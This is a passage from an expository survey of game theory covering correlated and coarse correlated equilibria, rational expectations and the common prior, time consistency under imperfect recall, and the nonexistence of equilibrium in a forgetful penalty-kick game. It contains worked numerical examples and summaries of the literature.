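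Two copies of each strategy are enough, however many types Ann has. Hellman (2013), in *Weakly rational expectations*, argues by merging types. If yielding is best under each of several beliefs, it is also best under a weighted average of them, so one can merge types that take the same action without making anyone irrational. To preserve one type's expectation, one keeps that type separate and merges all the others that take the same action, which leaves at most two types taking that action.

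In Chicken, the original game can also produce every expectation that the doubled game can, though not always in the same equilibrium. Doubling makes more of a difference in a game by Lloyd Shapley, which amounts to rock-paper-scissors with 5 for the winner, 4 for the loser and 0 each for a tie. Suppose a mediator picks one of the six combinations without a tie, with equal chances, and privately tells each player their move. If Ann gets "paper", Bob is equally likely to have "rock" or "scissors", so she expects 4.5. Now suppose Ann's "paper" messages come on cards, which are blue half the time when Bob has "rock" and white otherwise. With a blue card, Ann knows that she will win, so she expects 5. With a white card, the chance that Bob has "rock" is 1/3, so paper is worth 13/3, still more than rock (10/3) or scissors (4/3).

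Ann cannot expect 5 when she hears "paper" in any correlated equilibrium of the original game. To expect 5, she would have to hear "paper" only when Bob hears "rock". If Bob heard "scissors", he would then know that Ann was not playing paper and would do better with paper himself, so he can never hear "scissors". Ann then always does better with scissors than with rock, so she never hears "rock". If Bob heard "paper", he would therefore face only scissors and would switch to rock. That leaves Bob hearing only "rock", so Ann would always play paper, and Bob would switch to scissors.

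### How much the theorem rules out

Arieli (2008), in *Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations*, shows that in a large class of games, a player's rational expectations are all the numbers from the most the player can guarantee up to the highest payoff in the table. The class consists of games with a correlated equilibrium that gives every combination of actions some probability and in which the player would strictly lose by disobeying a recommended action. Common knowledge of rationality and a common prior therefore rule out very little in these games. Chicken and Shapley's game are both in the class, so the rational expectations run from 2 to 7 in Chicken and from 3 to 5 in Shapley's game.

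Hédoin (2016) notes in *Game Theory, Game Situations and Rational Expectations* that two players' expectations may also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the mediator in Chicken picks "both bold" 1% of the time and each of the other three outcomes 33% of the time. Following the advice is still best. A player who hears "be bold" believes the other will yield with probability 33/34, and so expects about 6.79. When both hear it, each expects 6.79, although no outcome pays them more than 12 in total, and each gets 0.

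Two-person zero-sum games are different. Aumann and Dreze prove that the only rational expectation in such a game is its value, the number v such that Ann can guarantee herself at least v on average and Bob can hold her to v. (Some games with forgetful players have no such number, as the section on the penalty kicker explains.) The proof has three steps:

1. Ann could always use the strategy that guarantees v. Every type of hers plays a best action given its beliefs, so every type expects at least v.
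2. By the same argument, every type of Bob's expects at least −v.
3. Let E be Ann's expected payoff under the common prior, before anyone learns their type. It is the average of what her types expect, so E is at least v. Bob's average is −E, so −E is at least −v. Hence E = v. An average of numbers that are all at least v can equal v only if each of them is v.

So a rational player of a zero-sum game cannot expect more than the game's value from the strategy they choose, whatever private information they have. In Chicken, by contrast, being told "be bold" raises Ann's expected payoff.

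### Objections to the common prior

The third step of this proof fails if Ann and Bob average with different probabilities. Aumann's 1987 paper gives a zero-sum example in which each player has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, Bob pays Ann 1. If only one plays safe, that player wins 2. If both take a risk, Ann wins 9 if their choices match and Bob wins 9 if they differ. Playing safe guarantees Ann at least 1 and limits Bob's loss to 1, so the value is 1. But suppose that, whatever advice they hear, Ann thinks a match is twice as likely as a mismatch and Bob thinks the opposite. Each then expects to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3 from the other by taking the recommended risk, but only 2 by playing safe against an opponent who takes a risk, so both take the risk.

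Aumann defends the common prior by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Tastes are personal, and nobody asks an expert what their own tastes should be. But people do ask experts for probabilities, and criticise those who let their wishes colour their judgment. People with different information may reasonably disagree, but Aumann sees no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always had exactly the same information. He also makes the practical argument that, without a common prior, theory excludes too little. In any two-person game with no weakly dominated actions, both players may then expect nearly their highest possible payoff.

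The practical argument shows that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defence purely formal. Hédoin also finds it unclear what the prior stands for in the paper on rational expectations, and notes that Aumann and Dreze give no hint of how players might learn the right probabilities. Hellman points out that small changes in the players' beliefs can destroy a common prior, and that its existence may depend in subtle ways on what players believe about each other's beliefs.

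Hellman also shows that Aumann and Dreze's result holds under weaker assumptions. The players' beliefs need only agree on average about how likely each combination of actions is, and players need only act rationally in situations to which this shared distribution gives positive probability. The set of rational expectations then stays the same even if a player suspects that another is irrational. These weaker assumptions allow for disagreement about what others believe, but they do not cover the zero-sum example, where Ann and Bob disagree about the actions themselves.

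Nau and McCardle (1990) offer a different reply in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*. They derive a weakened form of the common prior from the requirement that an outsider should not be able to make a certain profit from the players taken together. Ann and Bob violate this requirement in the example, because an outsider could offer each of them a bet that wins 1 if they are right about the match and loses 1.50 if they are wrong. Both would accept, and the outsider would make 0.50 for certain. But this is a Dutch book against the pair, and neither has inconsistent beliefs. Racegoers who disagree about the horses give the track a certain profit in the same way, and that does not obviously make any of them irrational.

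### Accepting the advice unseen

In all these cases, a player could hear the advice and then ignore it. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, studied a larger class of correlation schemes, including one in which players must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. Theorists now call such a scheme a coarse correlated equilibrium if it is stable. A player who accepts the scheme plays whatever action it picks, while one who refuses chooses an action without seeing the signal, and everyone else still follows theirs. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) compares the signal to a closed envelope that the player must either open and obey or leave closed.

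The condition is that for every fixed action b,

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over the player's own recommendations a as well as the others' actions s. A player who refuses must do the same thing whatever the signal would have been, as if all the signals belonged to one information set.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows how much this matters. The winner gets 1 from the loser, and a tie gives both players 0. Suppose a device picks one of the three moves at random and gives both players the same one. If they accept, they always tie and get 0. A player who refuses faces each move a third of the time, so any fixed action also earns 0 on average. Since neither gains by refusing, the scheme passes the coarse test. It fails the ordinary one, because a player who hears "rock" knows the other will play rock and can win with paper.

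Giving the players different moves does not help. In *Other Equilibrium Notions*, Fukuzawa and Stavroulakis use a device that picks one of the six combinations without a tie. It also passes the coarse test but fails the ordinary one, because a player who hears "paper" faces rock or scissors with equal probability and can raise the expected payoff from 0 to 1/2 by switching to rock. In Shapley's version, the same device passes the ordinary test, because following the advice always earns at least 4, while switching risks a tie that pays nothing.

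The two tests give the same result when every player has only two actions, as Forges and Ray note. In Chicken, suppose that Ann refuses the scheme and is always bold. Her action changes only when she would have heard "yield", so refusing benefits her if and only if disobeying "yield" does. The same holds for always yielding and disobeying "be bold". With three actions, a fixed choice replaces two different recommendations, and the effects can cancel. In the same-move scheme, always playing paper wins when the signal is "rock" and loses when it is "scissors".

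### When giving up the signal helps

Players can gain from being unable to act on a signal. Forges and Ray present Moulin and Vial's own example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top is always better than bottom for the row player. Once bottom is ruled out, left is always better for the column player, and top is then the best reply. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore top and left, worth 3 to each player. Suppose instead that a device picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Accepting its pick unseen is worth (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 to the row player, while refusing is worth 8/3 if the player then chooses top or middle and 1 if bottom. The column player's figures are the same, so both accept and gain 1 over the equilibrium. The scheme would fail if the row player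 could see the pick first, because a player told to play bottom would do better to play top and get 4 instead of 2.

The coarse test accepts schemes that give plainly bad advice. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) gives an example in which two players get 1 each if both choose A or both choose B, −1 each if one chooses A and the other B, −1.1 each if both choose C, and 0 otherwise. A device that picks "both A", "both B" or "both C" with equal chances gives each player 0.3 on average if both obey. If only one obeys, the other can't average more than 0 by always choosing the same action, so the scheme passes. But a player who hears "C" knows that obeying gives −1.1 and either other action gives 0. The scheme is stable only if something outside the game holds the players to their agreement.

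The coarse test also applies to some players who learn without any agreement. Roth considers players who look back over many rounds and ask whether one fixed action would have earned more. If everyone uses a learning method that makes this regret vanish over time, the overall record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To approach an ordinary correlated equilibrium, players must ask a finer question, such as whether they should have played paper every time they played rock. The first question requires only a running total for each action and one for the player's actual earnings. The second also requires separate totals for the rounds in which the player chose rock, paper or scissors.

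In experiments, people are more willing to follow a recommendation they have seen than to accept one in advance. Forges and Ray report that in Duffy and Feltovich's 2010 experiment with Chicken, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those from a device that was not a correlated equilibrium. Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta tested coarse schemes in 2020 with games much like Moulin and Vial's, and fewer than 10% of pairs accepted. Forges and Ray suggest that subjects may have disliked a scheme in which they fail to "win" in two outcomes out of three. But about 70% of subjects accepted an individual lottery that mimicked the scheme, so the odds alone can hardly explain the refusals. Subjects may have been reluctant to rely on a partner who also had to accept.

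## A fact learned and then forgotten: changing a plan in mid-game

Players who accept a correlated scheme unseen give up a signal before they receive it, but a player can also receive a signal, act on it once, and forget it before it matters again. Example 2 in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper is a small problem of this kind. They use it to show that a good plan can stop looking good in mid-game even if the player never visits an information set twice.

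### Ann sees a coin and forgets it

In this version of the example, a fair coin replaces the unnamed chance move. Ann sees how the coin lands, then either stops and takes 2 or continues. If she continues, she has to call heads or tails, but by then she has forgotten how the coin landed. If it landed heads, she gets 3 for a correct call and loses 6 for a wrong one. If it landed tails, she gets 4 for a correct call and loses 2 for a wrong one. The two nodes where she might be making the call form a single information set, so she must make the same call at both.

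| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after heads; continue after tails and call tails | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Continue after heads and call heads; stop after tails | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always continue and call heads | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Always continue and call tails | −6 | 4 | −1 |

The first plan is the best. Suppose Ann adopts it and the coin lands heads. She gets 2 if she stops as planned and 3 if she continues and calls heads, so she now wants to change her plan. The driver's similar wish depended on how he judged which exit he was at, but Ann knows how the coin landed because she has just seen it.

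No other plan avoids the problem. After heads, Ann does best to continue and call heads, and after tails, to continue and call tails. She cannot plan to do both, so whatever she plans, she will want to change it after at least one of the two results. She therefore has no time-consistent rule, whereas the driver had one, although it was a poor one.

### Remembering a change of plan

Whether Ann should act on her wish depends on what she will remember when she makes the call. If she remembers that she changed her plan, she calls heads and gets 3, but if she remembers only the original plan, she calls tails and loses 6. Changing the plan after every heads would earn her an average of 3.5 per play in the first case and −1 in the second.

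The tree does not show which case applies. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that a complete model should specify when the player can make decisions and how far she can use what she knows now to influence a choice she makes after forgetting it.

No strategy in the original game earns 3.5, because Ann would have to call heads at one node of an information set and tails at the other. If she can remember "I switched to calling heads", she can also work out the fact she forgot, that the coin landed heads.

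Ann's memory of her original plan can matter too. With the payoffs above, she could forget the plan and still work out at the final call that the best plan was to call tails. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* changes the payoffs so that a correct call earns 3 and a wrong one costs 6 after either result. Ann then has two equally good plans, each worth 2.5. She can continue only after tails and call tails, or continue only after heads and call heads. If she forgets which plan she chose, she cannot work it out from the payoffs, and a random guess loses 1.5 on average, so a cautious player might always stop.

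### Orders to a later self

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, found it hard to see how Ann, after heads, could change the final call she had planned. Under her original plan, she makes that call whenever the coin lands tails. Reaching it will therefore not seem unusual to her, so she will believe that she has followed the plan and will call tails. Battigalli regards this belief as part of what it means to have a plan.

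The point is clearer if a partner who knows the plan makes the final call without seeing the coin. If Ann continues after heads, the partner takes this as a sign that the coin landed tails.

This is why Battigalli lets a player who reconsiders change only her present action and her behaviour at information sets she would never reach by following the plan. Arriving at one of those sets would show her that she has departed from the plan. Battigalli calls this weaker test constrained time consistency. Under perfect recall, it is equivalent to ordinary time consistency.

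Ann's best plan passes. If she continued after heads, she would call tails and lose 6. Battigalli proves that an optimal plan always passes, but some inferior plans pass as well. For example, suppose Ann plans to continue only after heads and then call heads, which is worth 2.5. After tails, she would like to continue and call tails, but she expects to call heads and lose 2, so she stops.

Battigalli's test does reject the plan of always stopping, which Piccione and Rubinstein's single-visit test may accept. Suppose Ann always stops and expects that she would toss a coin if she had to make a call. Continuing would then be worth −1.5 after heads and 1 after tails, so she has no reason to change either action by itself. Under Battigalli's test, she can also change the call, since her plan never reaches it. After heads, she would continue in the hope that her later self takes this as a sign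 to call heads. But after tails, she would want continuing to be a sign to call tails, and her later self could not tell the two cases apart. Battigalli claims only that the player may "hope" to send such a signal.

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the test suits a team whose members cannot communicate well. But someone who cannot pass on information, such as their officer who cannot describe the enemy's position, may still be able to pass on an order. Similarly, a person who cannot memorise a long report may still remember what it led them to decide.

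This is realistic, but the order conveys the relevant information. If Ann can send her partner the order "call heads" or "call tails", the partner has two information sets at the final call instead of one, and together they can earn 3.5. Battigalli thinks a model should include this possibility explicitly, which would make it a different decision problem.

### Reconsidering only on the first visit

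Joseph Halpern's contribution to the 1997 debate, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, has two parts. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the first reviews four kinds of time consistency. One assumes that a player reconsiders only on the first visit to an information set, as mentioned earlier for the driver. Halpern shows that under this assumption, optimal and time-consistent strategies coincide in a class of problems that includes the driver's, because a driver who is sure he is at the first exit makes the same calculation he made in the bar.

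Piccione and Rubinstein doubt the assumption because a player who decides to keep her plan could have made the same decision on an earlier visit. Halpern and Rafael Pass later clarified when the assumption makes sense. If a player always reconsiders when she reaches an information set, she first reconsiders on her first visit. If the urge to reconsider comes at random, it may come on a later visit, and she has to allow for that. Neither case helps Ann, who sees the coin only once and wants to change her plan then.

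The second part of Halpern's paper is more relevant to Ann's problem. Halpern replaces information sets with a model from computer science in which each player has a local state, a record of everything the player currently has in mind. This can include the strategy in use and any changes to it. Ann's local state could contain her original plan, her current plan or no plan, and each version determines what she does at the final call. Piccione and Rubinstein note that no other paper in the 1997 symposium tried to enrich the model in this way.

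Halpern and Pass recommend starting with a game in which everyone remembers everything, then adding forgetfulness. The game tree for bridge, for example, would show only what a player with a perfect memory could not know, such as the other players' cards. A separate description of the player would specify what the player keeps track of.

### How much memory is enough

Some kinds of forgetting never make a player want to abandon the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give a condition for this in problems without absentmindedness. Whenever the paths to two nodes in the same information set separate at a chance move, the player must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. If this condition holds, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. The condition allows the player to forget her own actions but not what she has learned about chance. Ann's problem violates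 it because the paths to her final call separate at the coin and then pass through different information sets.

The proof that an optimal strategy is time consistent shows why chance matters. Suppose the best plan is not time consistent because some new behaviour from information set X onwards looks better. If we split every information set that contains both nodes after X and other nodes, the player can act differently in the two parts. In this altered game, the player can use a strategy that follows the old plan up to X and the new one from there, which earns more than the old plan. By Isbell's result on players who are not absentminded, some pure strategy in the altered game earns at least as much as this combined strategy.

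This pure strategy can lead to at most one part of a split set. The paths to one part pass through X and the paths to the other do not, so by the condition they cannot separate at a chance move. They must separate at one of the player's own moves, where a pure strategy takes only one branch. The player can therefore use the same action in both parts, which means the strategy was already available in the original game and the old plan was not the best one. This argument fails in Ann's problem because the coin can take her to either part of the final information set.

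When the condition does not hold, a time-consistent plan can also be bad. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6, chance decides the order in which the player reaches two information sets. She can stop or continue at each, and does not know whether she has already been to the other. Suppose she earns 3 by stopping at the first set she reaches, nothing by stopping at the second, and 2 by never stopping. The best plan is to stop at both sets, which earns 3. But if she plans to continue at both, then at either set she thinks she is equally likely to be there first or second. Stopping now is worth 3/2. Continuing now and stopping at the other set, if she has not yet been there, is worth 1. Continuing at both is worth 2, so she keeps to her plan.

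*Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games* (Kline, 2005) describes two levels of memory weaker than perfect recall. A player with occurrence memory, a condition due to Okada, remembers every information set she has visited but may forget what she did there. Such a player satisfies Piccione and Rubinstein's condition. In a 2002 paper on the minimum memory needed for optimality and time consistency to coincide, Kline showed that the weaker condition of A-loss recall is enough. Under A-loss recall, a player may also forget something she observed, as long as she made different choices earlier in the cases she now confuses.

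For example, suppose Ann picks one of two rooms, bets on the painting she finds there, and later forgets both the room and the painting. This is compatible with A-loss recall because the two cases she can no longer tell apart differ in her own choice of room. If she knows her plan, and under it she always picks the left-hand room, she can work out which painting she saw. But if she continues whichever way a coin lands, she can't work out the result from her plan.

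### Equilibrium at every information set

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out, because it does not require players to act optimally at information sets that play never reaches. Kreps and Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 to exclude such threats. It combines strategies with beliefs about where each player is within each information set. At every information set, reached or not, the player's strategy for the rest of the game must be optimal given those beliefs. At unreached information sets, the beliefs must be the limit of those that players would hold if everyone took every action with at least some small probability, as that probability goes to zero.

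Under perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Kline proves that this remains true under A-loss recall but can fail when players forget more. In one of Kline's examples, a lone player's only sequential equilibrium earns 3/2 on average, although another strategy earns 2. Sequential equilibrium requires the player to do the best she can from each information set onwards, which no longer guarantees that her strategy is the best for the whole game.

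Ann's problem has no sequential equilibrium, because whatever her plan, she wants to change it after heads or after tails. Halpern and Pass also object that the definition of sequential equilibrium lets her consider changes that the game does not allow, in which she makes different calls at two nodes of the same information set. They propose two replacements, one for players who commit to a strategy before play and one for players who can reconsider during it.

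The ex ante version is for players who commit. A player's strategy must still be the best at every information set, but only among strategies that respect the information sets. Halpern and Pass say that a set Y comes after a set X if every path to a node in Y passes through X. A player who reconsiders at X may change only what she does at X and at the sets after it. Ann's final call does not come after "heads", because she can also reach it after tails. After heads, she can therefore compare stopping only with continuing and then calling tails, so she stops as planned.

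By itself this rule is too lenient, because it also accepts Ann's second-best plan, which is not a Nash equilibrium of her one-player game. Halpern and Pass therefore let players consider changes at several information sets together. Every path to the final call passes through either "heads" or "tails", so when Ann considers changes at both, she can change the call as well, and the rule then accepts only her best plan. Since a player can always consider all her information sets together, every equilibrium of this kind is also a Nash equilibrium.

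In this version, the belief assigned to a node is the probability that play passes through it at some point, given that play reaches the information set. The driver instead asks himself which exit he is at now. Under absentmindedness, the beliefs can add up to more than 1, and for the driver's best plan they are 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. Halpern and Pass evaluate a change of plan from the first node that play reaches in the set, so the driver keeps to his best plan.

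A player's beliefs must also cover which strategies the others drew before play. Suppose Ann uses one strategy with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. She goes left nine times in ten under the first strategy and one time in ten under the second. Bob should then give the first strategy a probability of 18/19 if he is at the node after "left", but only 2/11 if he is at the node after "right". The difference matters to him if Ann moves again and he has to predict her move, even if he cannot tell which of the two nodes he is at.

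Halpern and Pass prove that an ex ante sequential equilibrium exists in every finite game if players may draw a behaviour strategy at random before play and then follow it. Otherwise, even a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

Hillas and Kvasov developed a similar concept at about the same time, and Hillas's comments influenced some of Halpern and Pass's definitions. The two pairs differ over how to treat an absentminded player who reaches an information set that her plan should have avoided. Halpern and Pass treat her arrival there as a slip, after which she returns to the plan. Hillas and Kvasov assume that she is following the strategy closest to her plan that could have brought her there, so she may expect to depart from the plan in the same way again.

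### Letting players reconsider

For the interim version, Halpern and Pass build opportunities to reconsider into the game itself. Before each move, there is a small probability ε that the player gets an opportunity to choose a new strategy. This happens at most once per play. The player remembers the new strategy, so the nodes that follow belong to new information sets. A strategy is an interim equilibrium of the original game if, as ε shrinks to zero, players in equilibrium end up doing the same thing whether or not they get the opportunity.

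Ann has no such strategy. After heads, she continues and calls heads if she has an opportunity to reconsider, but stops if she doesn't. The driver has none either, since he leaves with a probability close to 1/3 at ordinary exits but close to 2/3 when he can reconsider. Halpern and Pass see nothing inconsistent in this behaviour, because the ordinary and the reconsidered decisions belong to different information sets in the enlarged game. It is still unclear whether the enlarged game describes the same forgetful player, since Ann can do better in it by remembering a plan that reveals how the coin landed.

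If players do not remember the change, the new nodes go back into the old information sets. The same construction then gives the test in which a player changes only the action at the current visit. In 2019, Lambert, Marple and Shoham extended this test to information sets that play never reaches, and proved that there is always a strategy that passes.

### When forgetting is a choice

The two versions agree more often if players choose what to forget. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018), each player picks a computer program to play the game, and the computation it uses lowers the player's utility. Two histories are in the same information set if they leave the program in the same internal state. A player may choose a program with fewer states because remembering more would lower the player's utility overall.

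Halpern and Pass rework Ann's problem in this form. A simple program stops after heads, and continues and calls tails after tails. Ann earns 3 on average with it, with no deduction for using it. A larger program makes the right call after either result, but using it deducts 0.75 from her payoff however the coin lands, so she earns 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75 on average. Ann therefore chooses the simple program, which means choosing to forget how the coin landed.

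After heads, the simple program gives Ann 2 and the larger one gives her 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, so she wants to switch. The simple program is therefore not an interim equilibrium. It is an ex ante equilibrium, because that definition excludes any switch that would change the cost of histories that do not pass through the present state. The larger program would also have cost Ann 0.75 after tails, which mattered to her when she chose a program but no longer does once she has seen heads.

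Suppose instead that Ann pays for the extra memory only when she uses it, after heads. At a cost of 0.75, the larger program earns 2.25 after heads and 4 after tails, an average of 3.125. She now prefers it from the start. At a cost of 1.25, it earns 1.75 after heads, so she prefers the simple program both before and after the toss. Halpern and Pass call such costs local, meaning that a change at one state does not affect the cost of histories that avoid that state. With local costs, the gain from a change, judged in advance, equals the gain judged at the state multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. The two gains therefore always have the same sign, and the ex ante and interim equilibria coincide.

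Costs are local if players are charged for running time or for the memory a program uses as it runs, but a charge for the total number of states is local only if players cannot switch to a program with a different number of states. Halpern and Pass think this restriction is reasonable if the states represent hardware, which a player cannot acquire in mid-game.

An equilibrium may still fail to exist. If randomising slightly lowers a player's payoff in rock-paper-scissors, a player who randomises can always do better with some fixed move, yet no pair of fixed moves is stable. But if the players choose from a finite set of programs and a Nash equilibrium exists, there is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same outcomes. If every extra state lowers a player's payoff, every Nash equilibrium is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium, because players drop any states their programs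 never reach, and an empty threat would need such a state.

The two versions also agree only if players judge a change from the first time their program enters a state. Halpern and Pass consider a person who checks the program at a random moment, sees its current state and decides whether to replace the program. That person has to consider how often the program has already been in that state. In a version of the driver's problem with local costs, a Nash equilibrium exists but an interim equilibrium does not.

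## The forgetful penalty kicker: a game with no equilibrium

A lone forgetful player always has a best plan, even if she later wants to abandon it. If she has an opponent, there may be no pair of plans that both players want to keep. The variant of Kuhn's game in the first section is one example. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives another, in which a player forgets only one of her own choices.

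### Two choices that have to match

In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues present a variation of Wichardt's example as a penalty kick. The kicker picks left or right before the whistle, and again just before she shoots, when she has forgotten her first choice. If the two choices differ, the shot fails. If they match, she shoots to that side, and the goalkeeper, who has seen neither choice, has to guess where to dive. The game is zero-sum, with these payoffs for the kicker:

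| Kicker's choices | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −1 | 3 |
| Left, right | −1 | −1 |
| Right, left | −1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 3 | −1 |

Let a and b be the probabilities that she picks left at her first and second choice, and t the probability that the keeper dives left. In behaviour strategies her two lotteries are independent, so her expected payoff is

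U = 4[ab(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − b)t] − 1,

where the square brackets contain her chance of scoring.

To see that no Nash equilibrium exists, consider the possible values of t in turn.

- Suppose t is below 1/2. The keeper leaves the left side open more often, so the kicker's only best reply is to pick left both times. But against that, the keeper should always dive left.
- Suppose t is above 1/2. The same argument applies with the sides swapped.
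- Suppose t is exactly 1/2. A shot to either side goes in half the time, so the kicker only wants to avoid a mismatch. With separate lotteries, she can do that only by always picking left or always picking right. The keeper should then dive to that side every time.

In an ordinary penalty kick, where the kicker makes only one choice, both players would toss a fair coin and neither could do better. If the forgetful kicker tosses a fair coin at each choice, half her attempts fail because her two choices don't match, and the keeper saves half of the rest, so her payoff is 0. She could get 1 by always picking left, but only until the keeper adjusted.

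### What each player can guarantee

The maxmin value of the game is the most the kicker can guarantee. A keeper who knows a and b dives to the side the kicker is more likely to shoot at, so her chance of scoring is the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). Their product is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. She reaches 1/4 by tossing a fair coin at each choice, so the maxmin value is 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.

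The minmax value is the lowest expected payoff the keeper can hold the kicker to. Suppose he dives one way with probability t and the other way with probability 1 − t. A kicker who knows t always shoots at the side he covers less often, so she scores with probability t or 1 − t, whichever is larger. The keeper minimizes this probability by diving each way half the time, and the kicker's expected payoff is then 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1.

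In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium exists exactly when these two values are equal. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the kicker gets u. The keeper can't push her below u by changing his strategy, so her strategy guarantees u and the maxmin value is at least u. She can't get more than u by changing hers, so his strategy holds her to u and the minmax value is at most u. Since the maxmin value never exceeds the minmax value, both equal u. Conversely, suppose the two values are equal. If she uses a strategy that guarantees this value and he uses one that holds her to it, she gets exactly this value and neither can do better by changing strategy.

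Tewolde and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, the gap between the two values is at most 2ε. The gap in the penalty game is 1, so whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them can gain 1/2 or more by changing strategy.

The forgetful player loses more for a mismatch under Wichardt's original payoffs. She wins or loses 1 when her choices match and loses 5 when they differ. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) writes these payoffs as a polynomial. The minmax value is 0. If she tosses a coin at each choice, she now loses 2.5 on average, so she does better to be predictable. She can guarantee −1 by always going left. This is the maxmin value, so the gap is again 1.

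### Where Nash's proof breaks down

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and by Kuhn's theorem, players with perfect recall can use behaviour strategies instead. In one standard proof of Nash's theorem, a fixed-point theorem shows that there are two strategies that are best replies to each other. The fixed-point theorem requires that any blend of two best replies to the same strategy is also a best reply. This holds if a player's payoff is linear in her own strategy, because a blend then earns the weighted average of its parts' payoffs.

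The kicker's payoff contains the product ab, so it isn't linear in her strategy. When the keeper dives each way half the time (t = 1/2), "always left" (a = b = 1) and "always right" (a = b = 0) both earn 1, but the strategy halfway between them (a = b = 1/2) earns 0. Her best reply therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as t rises past 1/2.

The game has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. If the kicker tosses one coin before the match to decide between "left twice" and "right twice", her choices always match and the keeper can only guess, so she guarantees 1 and the gap closes. But she would have to remember the coin toss, and from it she would know her first choice, which is why Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies.

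### When an equilibrium survives forgetting

Payoffs need not be linear for an equilibrium to exist. Rosen's theorem guarantees one whenever each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, meaning that a blend of two strategies earns at least the average of what they earn separately. In Wichardt's game, the forgetful player's payoff is not concave because it depends on the product of that player's two probabilities.

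Leon and colleagues show that checking whether a game is concave is computationally hard in general. They offer a series of increasingly powerful tests, and almost every concave game passes one of them. They also compute the nearest game that satisfies a related but stricter condition. For Wichardt's game, this nearest game has no product term, but its other terms differ so much from the original's that the forgetful player always prefers to go right. The new game has an equilibrium, but it no longer poses the original problem.

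The kicker has A-loss recall, since she forgets only her own action. In the previous section, this was enough to make optimal and time-consistent plans coincide for a lone player. It doesn't guarantee an equilibrium against an opponent, but there is an exact test for whether one exists. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) compares a two-player game of this kind with a version in which both players remember their own actions. Remembering splits each information set that mixes different past actions into several sets. The original game has an equilibrium if and only if the version with memory has one in which players behave the same way at all the sets that come from the same original set.

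The reason is that players with A-loss recall can still carry out every deterministic plan despite forgetting. A deterministic plan leads to at most one of the split sets, so the player can simply choose the action for that one. For example, a kicker who always starts with left needs no memory to pick left again. So if a player can't gain by switching from a strategy to a deterministic plan in one version of the game, they can't in the other. A-loss forgetting only prevents a player from matching a later action to the outcome of an earlier lottery.

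In the penalty game, a kicker who remembers her first choice can guarantee 1, but only by choosing left or right with equal probability and then repeating that choice. She therefore behaves differently at the two split sets, so by the theorem the forgetful game has no equilibrium.

Čermák and colleagues also give an example where an equilibrium still exists. Player 1 again makes two choices and forgets the first, but player 2 now in effect names one of three results, which are both left, both right, or a mismatch. If player 2 names the actual result, player 1 receives 3 for a match or 1 for a mismatch, and otherwise nothing. With a perfect memory, player 1 would produce each kind of match one time in five and a mismatch three times in five, for an average of 0.6. The forgetful player can produce the same frequencies, and so loses nothing, by going left with probability (5 + √5)/10, or about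 0.72, at the first choice and, independently, with probability (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28, at the second. Although the payoffs are whole numbers, these probabilities are irrational, so a computer cannot write the exact equilibrium as a list of fractions.

For players who forget more, half of the theorem still holds. An equilibrium of the remembering version is also an equilibrium of the forgetful game if players act the same way at all information sets split from the same original set. But the forgetful game may have further equilibria, because forgetting can remove the deviations that would have ruled them out.

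### How hard it is to tell

Even with the complete game tree, a computer may need a very long time to find out whether an equilibrium exists. Computer scientists sort questions into classes by difficulty. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. A question is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and nobody knows a fast method that answers such questions in all cases.

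Čermák and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even under A-loss recall. They turn a standard logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether all the conditions on a list can hold together. Each condition specifies a true-or-false value for each of three variables, and it holds if at least one of them has the specified value. In the game, the forgetful player picks a condition and the opponent tries to guess it. A wrong guess earns the forgetful player 1. After a correct guess, she forgets which condition she picked and sets its three variables one by one. She earns 1/2 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails.

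If one set of values satisfies every condition, she can always use those values and pick a condition at random, which is part of an equilibrium. If no set does, she would like to fit the values to the condition she picked. Like the kicker, she can do so only by always making the same pick, which makes her predictable.

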